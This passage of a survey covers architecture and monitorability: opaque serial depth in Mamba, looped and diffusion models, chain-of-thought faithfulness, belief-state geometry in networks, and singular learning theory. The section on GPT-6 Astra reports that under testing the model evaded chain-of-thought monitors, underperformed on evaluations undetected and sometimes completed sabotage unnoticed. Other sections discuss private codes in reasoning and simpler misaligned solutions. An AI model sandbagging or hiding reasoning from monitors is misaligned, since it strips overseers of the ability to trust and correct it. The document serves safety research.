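The figure for recurrent networks doesn't apply to Mamba. Mamba's update multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another. Two successive updates equal one update of the same form, so a circuit can combine 1,000 of them in about ten rounds of pairwise merging. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even though Mamba normally runs one token at a time. This merging doesn't work for recurrent networks with more complicated updates.

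A looped transformer that runs 60 layers twice has the same depth as a conventional model with 120 layers. But if a small change lets early layers also read what later layers stored for previous tokens, the unreadable path can continue from token to token, and its depth grows with the length of the text.

### A diffusion model and its half-readable drafts

DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times. For a longer answer, it adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one. Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, studied how much of this process people can follow.

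Each revision passes two things to the next. One is the current canvas of tokens, which anyone can read. The other is a vector for each position:

s = softmax(ℓ) · W_E

Here ℓ contains the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, softmax converts them into probabilities, and W_E is the table of token vectors. The result is an average of those vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It can represent several candidate words at once, and nobody can read it directly.

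If the vectors count as unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 revisions, and the upper bound on opaque serial depth is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound for the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If the vectors count as readable, the path ends after one revision, and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would make the larger bound about a third as high.

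To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers altered the mixture at each position so that only tokens with a probability above 3% still carried information. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science questions. On 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations, more than 85% of the surviving tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or one nearby, even in the first revisions. So most of what the model needed to pass on was guesses about its own wording. This result depended on the filter, however. Keeping the eight most likely tokens also preserved performance, but many of those tokens fitted no category, and the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

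A reader may understand each draft but not how the model got from one to the next. When DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer before explaining, it first answered 9. It then filled in the explanation further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is right if 400 doesn't count. In another test, the model had to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and only then replaced it. A monitor that saw only the finished text would miss a step that the answer depended on.

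Despite this, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on standard tests of monitorability. This may be partly because the test answers ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order like any other language model. Engels and colleagues also warn against extending the result to other latent-reasoning models. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its vectors toward the meanings of actual tokens. The vectors could be much harder to interpret in a design without that feature, or after a large amount of reinforcement learning.

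### A definition that doesn't need a finished model

Deciding between 608,016 and 23,571 took experiments on a trained model, which come too late for a developer still choosing what to build. To judge whether a step is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested either testing whether people or monitors can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone, or looking at what training optimised the step to do. Text that training has pushed to resemble human writing should keep its human meanings, unless another training incentive outweighs that push.

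Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the second idea into rules that a developer can apply before training. They published a first version in September 2026. A step counts as readable if pre-training on material that humans understand gave its outputs their initial meaning, later training adds no new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different type of data. The researchers call the longest path between readable steps NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

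Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change NLS depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues defined the measure this way because nobody can know before training how legible the text will remain. As a result, a model whose reasoning no one can follow may still have a low NLS depth.

The two approaches disagree about DiffusionGemma. It has a high NLS depth regardless of what later experiments find, because pre-training on text did not give its vectors a clear human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues accept that interpretability tools can often decode the vectors, but they doubt that the tools can fully replace readable text and expect them to work less well on larger models. Diffusion models that pass on only tokens have a low NLS depth, although Sheffield and colleagues suspect that these models' drafts will be harder to follow than ordinary chains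 of thought.

They also changed the rules for circuits. A gate may now compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. Partly because one gate can do more, Gemma 3's smallest version comes out at 1,954 instead of 4,490, so figures from the two measures can't be compared directly. For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

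where d is the length of the vectors, S the number of tokens in the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 60-layer model with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If it fed its hidden state back for 1,000 steps, the depth would exceed 5 million.

No open-source model that reasons in written text has an NLS depth above 17,000. If past trends continued, ordinary scaling would double the depth only every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning would therefore be easy to distinguish from normal growth. Smaller differences in depth are less reliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth largely because of a routine that rescales 16 numbers. The routine runs twice in each of 61 layers and adds 100 steps each time, for a total of 12,200. It has no learned weights and can't be doing any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues concede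 that their definition misclassifies it.

### Having to write and writing faithfully

A model with low opaque depth has to do long serial reasoning in text, but the text can still omit or misstate what matters to a monitor. A harmful act that takes little planning may need no written reasoning. Even a long plan might leave out the motive, since a model can work through the steps of a task without recording why it is doing them.

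Tests from 2025 were fairly encouraging. Emmons and colleagues, and separately Deng and colleagues, gave models tasks that they could do well only with a chain of thought and tried to get them to hide their behaviour from a monitor. The models struggled to do the tasks well while evading the monitor. Another worry is that a model might use ordinary words as a private code. Sheffield and colleagues cite a relevant experiment from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a base model trained on paraphrased reasoning performed about as well as one trained on the original. If much of the useful content had been in a code that depended on exact wording, the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

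Evidence from September 2026 is more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and fewer violations of safety restrictions than with Sol.

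Astra's monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations, not just on adversarial tests, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card describes monitorability as significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter outputs can't fully explain the decline.

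OpenAI also measured how well its models follow instructions to alter their reasoning text. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. A model that can alter its reasoning text on request may also be able to do so without being asked, although the test doesn't show that it does.

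Architecture may be part of the cause. Kahn describes reports that Astra uses a looped design for part of its network. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear. They note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

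Even a threefold increase would be tiny compared with the thousandfold increase that latent reasoning allows. If the loops first appeared in Astra, they also can't explain why control over reasoning text had already risen about ninefold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. At least some of the decline therefore probably has a cause that the serial-depth argument doesn't cover. Training is an obvious candidate, because Sheffield and colleagues note that when developers penalise bad outputs, signs of misbehaviour can become less visible in the chain of thought too.

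### Checking the condition before training

The serial-depth argument was first made about transformers, but its formal version assumes only a known sequence of computations with some readable points. Researchers can therefore apply it to Mamba, a looped transformer and a diffusion model, and get a separate result for each. Understanding induction heads gave them no similar rule for other architectures, so they had to test Mamba by experiment.

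The argument fails once the unreadable path is long enough for the reasoning in question, because the model then no longer has to write that reasoning down. A developer can calculate the path's length from a proposed design before training the model. That is an advantage for a theory meant to guide decisions about future systems, although nobody has established how long the path would need to be for a given harmful plan.

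The calculation is informative mainly when the upper bound is low, because a low bound limits how much hidden serial reasoning a model can do. A high bound doesn't show that the model does much of it. DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016 under the pessimistic assumption, but in the tests the model mostly used its unreadable vectors to pass along guesses about words.

People outside a company can do the calculation only if they know the architecture. Several safety experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about other developers copying its design and taking it further, which would be hard to detect without disclosure. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of the figure for a public model, calculated in the same way. Pachocki's comparison is similar, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture either, so outsiders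 can't convert his "factor of two" into a number.

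## Belief states: one theory of prediction tested in transformers and recurrent networks

Serial depth limits how much a model can compute without writing anything down, but this limit doesn't show what the model computes. Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives a partial answer for systems that predict sequences. The theory assumes only that a system predicts well, and nothing about attention, layers or gradient descent.

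The theory deals with sources whose output depends on hidden states that an observer can't see. To predict such a source as well as possible, an observer must track a belief state or something that carries the same information. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the observer has seen so far. "Belief" is a technical term here, and a few lines of code can track a belief state.

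### One update by hand

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. It then stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. An observer who starts out thinking the two states equally likely and sees a 1 updates that belief in two stages.

1. Weigh the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source was in A is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73.
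2. Allow for a switch. The probability that the source is in A now is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68.

The observer should then expect another 1 with probability 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.64. The order of the observations also matters, because a 1 followed by a 0 leaves the belief in A at 0.40, while a 0 followed by a 1 leaves it at 0.51. An observer who only counted the 1s would treat these two histories as the same and predict less accurately.

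For any number of states, the rule is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here η is the list of current probabilities and x is the new token. T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the source emits x and moves from the first state to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

A good predictor must therefore learn the rules of the source during training and then work out, as it reads each new sequence, which state the source is in.

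### A fractal inside a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token represents these belief states. The main data source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own token with probability 0.85.

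A belief state over three hidden states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The researchers calculated the ideal belief state for every possible input and plotted the points. Each new token maps the pattern onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the points form a fractal. The prediction that this shape would appear inside a network was demanding, because few other theories would give anyone a reason to look for it there.

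They then looked for a linear map from the network's activity to the triangle:

b ≈ W a + c

In this formula, a is the list of 64 numbers in the final residual stream, b is the list of three ideal probabilities, and W and c are the same for every input. A map fitted by ordinary linear regression reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training, which means the architecture alone didn't produce it. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

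Mess3 is a limited test, however, because its three next-token probabilities are enough to calculate the three state probabilities. Any network that predicts the next token correctly must therefore contain the belief state in some form. A second source gives stronger evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs it to predict the third. After the first bit, a network that represented only its next-token prediction would not distinguish a 0 from a 1.

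Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched distances between ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full geometry, so the map worked only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

Part of this result follows from a theorem Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001, which shows that a recurrent network can't predict optimally unless its state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future. But a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues could offer only a hypothesis for transformers. The representation doesn't have to be linear either, since another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly without representing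 the beliefs linearly. The linear form is therefore a finding about the solutions that gradient descent reaches, which puts it at the middle level of abstraction.

### The same geometry in four architectures

The 2024 paper predicted that other architectures would show the same geometry if they had a residual stream and learned by predicting future tokens. Keenan Pepper soon found it in recurrent networks trained on the same sources. Riechers, Elliott and Shai then ran a larger comparison in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025). They trained four-layer networks of four types on each of four sources. The types were a transformer, a plain recurrent network, and two recurrent designs (an LSTM and a GRU) with gates that control what the network remembers.

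All four architectures learned essentially the same geometry for each source, and networks with random weights lacked it. In the transformers and LSTMs, the angles between belief states matched the theory with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. The 2024 prediction was narrower than it needed to be, because it was about the residual stream, which ordinary recurrent networks don't have.

"Quantum" in the title refers to the sources. Some sources produce sequences that would need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary model, but have a compact description in the mathematics of a single quantum bit. The belief states for one such source lie in a flat disc instead of a triangle. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and they could represent the disc because their activity consists of continuous numbers. The researchers also tested the rival explanation that the networks learn an ordinary approximation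 based on the last three tokens. This approximation has 64 states, the same as the number of units in each layer, but it fitted the networks' activity much less well.

The experiments used sequences of only eight tokens and a single random seed. Still, they provide the kind of evidence that a theory above the transformer level needs, because the researchers derived the geometry from the data source alone and then found it in networks that process sequences in quite different ways. Researchers studying induction, by contrast, had to trace the circuit from scratch in Mamba.

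### How attention bends the update

The ideal update is recursive, because each new belief depends on the previous one. A recurrent network can follow this rule token by token. An attention layer reads all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions, so it can't account for what the observer already believed when each token arrived.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best that attention could do under this constraint:

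constrained belief = π + Σ_s [P(state now | token s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any tokens arrive. Each token s adds its own correction, computed as if s were the only evidence.

The constrained formula adds a separate correction for each observation, so it overstates the evidence when several observations favor the same state. In the two-state source from earlier, a single 1 raises the belief in A from 0.50 to 0.68, a correction of 0.18. The correction shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each later step, because the source may have switched. After two 1s in a row, the constrained formula gives 0.83, while the ideal update gives 0.78. After four, the formula gives 1.04, which isn't a possible probability, while the ideal update gives 0.84.

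In one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations just after attention formed a fractal that differed from the ideal one but closely matched the constrained formula's prediction. The rest of the layer, which processes each token separately, then transformed this fractal into one close to the ideal.

The formula also predicts how much attention each earlier token should get. In Mess3, the weight should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. For x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the trained network's attention followed this pattern almost regardless of the input tokens.

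If x is above one third, the factor becomes negative. At x = 0.5, the source never stays in the same state, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't represent this alternation. Transformers with one head did get the geometry wrong, and adding a second head, which pushed the belief in the opposite direction, fixed this. Working this out requires both the theory of prediction and a description of attention.

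The correction fits best when the tokens are only moderately informative about the hidden state. It gets the direction of the token vectors wrong at the first two positions, and the researchers don't know why. They also have no formula for the final bending step.

If developers stopped using attention, the general theory would probably still apply, because it predicts which beliefs a good predictor ends up with, and this prediction has already held in recurrent networks. The correction predicts how a transformer reaches those beliefs and what error it makes in the process, so researchers would have to derive a new one for a new architecture. That work could matter for safety even if the final beliefs are the same. Riechers and colleagues note that how an architecture updates its beliefs probably affects how it generalises to data unlike its training data, and alignment researchers worry most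 about unfamiliar situations.

### Sources made of several parts

Real data come from many processes at once. If an observer tracks three possible states of the weather and three of the traffic as one system, there are nine combinations, and the belief state needs eight independent numbers. Tracking them separately takes two numbers each, or four in all, and loses no information as long as the weather and the traffic are independent given what the observer sees.

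In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five small sources running in parallel. They merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. A joint belief state over all five sources would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states would vary in only 10 in total. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135.

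The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the parts of a token, because an implausible part suggests that the whole token may be noise and that the observer should discount the other parts too. Separate beliefs can't represent that link, so they predict less well. The transformers still settled on about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps and added more only later. When a fifth of the tokens were random, they stayed close to the solution with separate beliefs throughout. Training thus has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others, and here it was strong enough that the transformers lost some accuracy. Recurrent networks showed the bias too, but less clearly as they got wider, so the bias may depend on architecture more than the geometry of a single belief does.

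Earlier evidence showed that researchers could read belief states from a network, but not that the network used them. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer uses them, working with pairs of simple automata that react to each other's output. They replaced the transformer's belief about one automaton with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered beliefs. The method didn't work for every source they tried.

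The separation can also break down when the model sees only part of the interaction. When one automaton's output was hidden, an ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained transformers needed 27 on average instead of 16. Text leaves out most of what its writers see and do, so language models may not separate their beliefs as neatly as the models in these experiments did.

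The automata that Ehrlich and colleagues call agents are just rules that use a memory to turn inputs into outputs. They prove that any sequence with two streams can be described as two such agents interacting. Finding separate beliefs about two agents inside a model is therefore no evidence that the source contained anything with goals.

### From synthetic sources to text

The sources in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A modern language model uses more than 50,000 tokens, and a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream. The model must therefore compress the belief state, and nobody knows which information is kept. Researchers also can't calculate the ideal belief states for English, so they have no targets for fitting the linear map.

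The theory's generality makes it harder to test on text. Any set of token sequences can be described as the output of a source with hidden states if the number of states may be infinite, just as any behaviour is optimal under some utility function. The theory therefore makes a specific prediction only once someone specifies the source.

The theory also describes perfect predictors, and language models are imperfect. In the small experiments, networks with lower loss had more accurate belief geometry, which suggests the theory holds approximately for good but imperfect predictors. Shai and colleagues left open how a predictor's remaining errors change its representations.

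Mixing sources is one way to make synthetic data more like real text. A real document usually stays one kind throughout, such as a recipe or a contract, so a reader has to work out both what kind it is and where in it they are. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* describes an experiment on synthetic data with this structure, in which the researchers predicted the geometry and then observed a transformer building it. The *Simplex Progress Report July 2025*, from Shai and Riechers's research organisation, suggests that induction heads are a natural way to work out which source a text comes from. If so, the theory of prediction explains why a transformer would develop that circuit.

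There is still little evidence from actual language models. One study, whose abstract appears on the research-summary website ScienceToStartup, used sparse autoencoders to search Google's Gemma-2-9B for the triangles and higher-dimensional equivalents that belief states would form. The researchers first checked their method on a synthetic source with known geometry, then found 13 candidate groups of features in Gemma. Features can form a triangle for other reasons, and identifying genuine belief states is a key challenge, according to the abstract.

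Most of this research also comes from a small group of researchers. Shai and Riechers co-wrote the 2024 study and three of the main follow-ups, and the study of interacting automata shares two authors with the one on separate beliefs. The experiments take few resources to repeat, so other groups could easily check them.

### What a belief state leaves out

In an interview with the Astera Institute, with which Simplex is affiliated, Shai and Riechers argue that without understanding the geometry of a system's internal activity, people are largely blind to its intentions. Belief states could supply at most part of that understanding, because in the expected-utility formula an agent's beliefs help determine the probabilities but not the utilities. For example, a doctor and a poisoner can agree exactly about what a dose will do but want different outcomes.

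Beliefs and aims are more closely connected in a model of human text, because writers have aims and a model that predicts their words well may have to estimate those aims. Ehrlich and colleagues cite earlier arguments that language models infer the agents behind a text. If a model answers by continuing the text as some character would, its belief about that character's aims could help a monitor predict what the model will do next. But the experiments with known belief states used sources without aims, so they can't show whether a monitor could use beliefs this way.

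Reinforcement learning weakens the connection again. It rewards an output for its results rather than for matching what a writer would have written, so the model's next token becomes partly a choice as well as a forecast. A separate theorem addresses whether an agent that reliably achieves goals must also model its environment. So far, researchers have found belief geometry in every architecture they have tried on small sources. The theory is more vulnerable to changes in the training objective, which developers are already making with reinforcement learning.

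## Singular learning theory: what the shape of the loss predicts about training

Computational mechanics describes what a good predictor has to represent, but many networks can predict the same data equally well and still behave differently on new data. Singular learning theory is an attempt to predict which of them training will produce. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it for over two decades as a general theory of statistical models. Much of the alignment research that uses it comes from Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms inside networks during training, which it calls developmental interpretability.

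### Why counting weights overstates complexity

Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters. This works for a straight line, because any change to the slope or the intercept gives a different line. But many changes to a neural network's weights do not change the function it computes. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged.

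*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a small example of a model with two weights, u and v, and loss (u + v)². Raising u by 1 and lowering v by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, and the best settings form a line instead of a single point.

Statisticians call such models singular because some small changes in the weights have no effect on the model's predictions. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to such changes, then has no inverse, and the standard formulas for large samples no longer apply.

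Watanabe's theory replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, λ. It is defined using the volume of weight settings near a solution that have a loss within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If the data determine all d weights of a model, λ is d/2. Each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers λ.

The losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂² show the difference. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, which has an area of 4, the first loss is below ε = 0.0001 on a disc with an area of about 0.0003. The second is below ε on a cross along the two axes, with an area of about 0.22. As ε shrinks, the area of the disc falls in proportion to ε, so the first loss has a coefficient of 1. The area of the cross falls roughly as the square root of ε, so the second has a coefficient of 1/2. The second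 solution is effectively simpler because its weights can be much less precise.

Counting the curved directions at the solution would miss this. At the centre of the cross, w₁²w₂² has no curvature in any direction, so the count would be 0, even though changing both weights at once raises the loss.

### When a more complex solution wins

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and adjusts these probabilities according to how well each setting predicts the data. After n examples, some regions of weight space hold more of the total probability than others. Watanabe's formula approximates the negative logarithm of a region's share, apart from a constant that is the same for every region:

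F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient there. The omitted terms grow no faster than log log n. The region with the lowest F is the most probable. Physicists call a quantity like F a free energy.

Both terms grow with the amount of data, but the first grows much faster. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and a coefficient 5 higher. B's lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.01n, and its greater complexity gives it a penalty of 5 log n. With 1,000 examples, the advantage is 10 and the penalty is about 35, so A is far more probable. The two are equal when n = 500 log n, near n = 4,200. Beyond that point B is more probable, and increasingly so as n grows.

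The change is also abrupt, with the odds going from 10 to 1 in favour of A to 10 to 1 in favour of B within about 500 examples. The theory therefore predicts that Bayesian learning can jump from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient is favoured however much data there is.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

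Mathematicians know the exact coefficient only for some simple models. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), these include deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. For other networks, researchers estimate the coefficient locally, around the weights that training found. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced this local quantity in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023).

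1. Start from the trained weights, w\*, and record the loss.
2. Take many small steps through nearby settings. Each step combines a push toward lower loss, a pull back toward w\* and some random noise.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited and compare it with the loss at w\*.

The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss − loss at w\*)

where β controls how strongly the steps favour low loss over random wandering. If the loss rises as a parabola in some direction, the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so that direction adds 1/2 to the estimate. In the ideal case it makes no difference whether the parabola is steep or shallow. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a free direction adds nothing.

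In practice the result depends on how far the random steps go. Ji and colleagues found that, with the usual settings, the steps in a model with a billion weights moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained solution. A pull strong enough to prevent this determined the estimate almost entirely. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a more direct way to measure the volume around a network, which needs fewer samples and also works for networks far from a minimum of the loss.

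### Stages in small models

In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a toy model of superposition, a network that must store more features than it has hidden units. With six features and two hidden units, it has only 18 weights. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in the relevant solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. A polygon with more corners represents more features, which lowers the loss but raises the learning coefficient.

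As the amount of data increased, the Bayesian probability shifted from polygons with fewer corners to polygons with more. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moved between the same kinds of polygon, toward lower loss and higher complexity. This is good evidence for the theory in a model small enough to check by calculation, but it doesn't show whether a large network has such a tidy set of solutions.

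Jesse Hoogland and colleagues next studied a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights while it learned to predict text. They used plateaus in the estimated coefficient to divide training into stages, then examined what the model learned in each. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and later formed previous-token heads and induction heads. The stages came from the shape of the loss alone, so their match with known circuits is informative. But the estimated coefficient fell slightly in one stage while the loss was still improving, which the simple trade-off between accuracy and complexity doesn't explain.

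Stages may also be harder to see in larger systems. In the dialogue *singular learning theory and bridging from ml to brain*, one participant accepts that a large model may show no clear plateau but suggests that a few special points in weight space may still dominate its path. That may be right, but without visible plateaus it is harder to say what would count against the theory.

### From measuring structure to choosing it

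Researchers use susceptibilities to study which part of a network is changing and which data are responsible, since a single coefficient for the whole network shows neither. The idea comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. Here the weak field is a small change in the training data, such as slightly more computer code, and the response is the change in the loss landscape around one part of the network. The calculation reuses the random steps taken to estimate the coefficient, so it doesn't require retraining the model.

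*Structural Inference* (2025) reports such measurements for a transformer with 3 million weights. Attention heads differed in how they responded to changes in the data, and these differences separated groups of heads that researchers already knew worked together. The main limitation was again the quality of the random sampling.

A related method estimates which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. The classical approach estimates how the final model would change if one example counted for slightly more, but this requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse in a singular model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inversion by checking, across many weight settings near the trained ones, whether the loss on a training example rises and falls with the behaviour of interest. The method also runs on large language models.

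*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) extends this to the course of training. If a network learns in stages, an example that helps in one stage may have no effect or do harm in another. A developer who measures influence only at the end of training could misjudge which data produced a behaviour.

*Patterning* (2026) addresses the inverse problem of finding data that would produce a desired structure. In a small language model, reweighting the training data made the induction circuit form earlier or later. In a second experiment, networks learned to check whether parentheses balance, a task that more than one algorithm can solve perfectly in training. Choosing data that changed the coefficients of the competing solutions influenced which algorithm the network learned.

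This second experiment is closer to alignment than the earlier ones. Two algorithms that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere, and developers can't detect the difference from the training loss. Here the theory provided a quantity to act on, and acting on it changed the outcome. However, language model developers don't have a list of the competing algorithms, so they can't yet apply the method in the same way.

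### A gridworld agent that heads for the corner

All the experiments above involve prediction, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to this case. They replace the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's average reward, and prove that a formula like Watanabe's still holds under certain conditions.

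Their test used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a piece of cheese by the shortest path. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent went through three phases. At first it moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. In the third phase it went directly to the cheese. At each transition the regret fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose, a pattern the researchers call opposing staircases.

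An agent in the second phase has learned a simple rule that earns a lot of reward but isn't the intended one. A tester who always put the cheese in the corner might think the agent had learned to look for cheese. According to the theory, training can pass through this phase because the simple rule has a lower coefficient, and its extra regret has not yet outweighed that advantage.

The experiment also helps compare levels of abstraction. An observer who described the agent only by its goal could say the goal seemed to change from the corner to the cheese, but would have no reason to expect that order. Singular learning theory predicts the order from the complexity of the two policies. So far the evidence comes from one simple environment, and reinforcement learning on language models involves far more complicated policies.

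### Why a correct objective may not be enough

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for applying the theory to alignment. It starts from the observation that most alignment methods, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from people's preferences, work by changing what a model learns from. These methods only indirectly affect the internal structure that determines what the model does in new situations.

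Good performance in training therefore doesn't rule out an inner alignment failure, in which the model has learned to pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue. Tests can catch some failures, but nobody can test every situation that a widely used system will meet. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers need to understand how training data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure affects its behaviour outside the training data.

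The free energy formula may favour a misaligned solution even when the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. This can happen when the aligned solution is complex and the misaligned one is simpler and only slightly less accurate, until there are enough data to favour the aligned solution. Better data or a more carefully written objective would remove this problem only if they changed the balance between loss and complexity.

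The amount of data needed depends on how often the two solutions differ in training. In the earlier example, a loss difference of 0.01 overcame a coefficient difference of 5 after about 4,200 examples. If the loss difference were 0.0001, because the two solutions gave different answers only in rare situations, it would take about 671,000 examples, roughly 160 times as many. The argument is strongest for situations that are rare in training, which may include those where misbehaviour would do the most harm.

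It also has two gaps. First, nothing in the theory shows that misaligned solutions are simpler than aligned ones. An AI system that helps in most situations and deceives people in a few might need more structure than one that always helps, in which case the preference for simplicity would favour the aligned system. Someone would have to measure the coefficients of real examples. Second, the formula describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent.

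### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Exact Bayesian learning requires far too much computation for a large network. Gradient descent follows one path through the possible weights, without any comparison of whole regions by their probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the weights it finds may not be the most probable. Their argument also depends on the hypothesis that training at a given step tends towards the same solutions as Bayesian learning with some number of examples, and that this number rises as training continues.

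kh, in *kh's shortform*, raises a related objection in the context of singular learning theory: gradient descent doesn't find the best possible weights. Networks trained from different random starting points often end up with similar losses, but kh attributes this to averaging over a very large number of components. Each network can settle in a different place and still have a typical loss.

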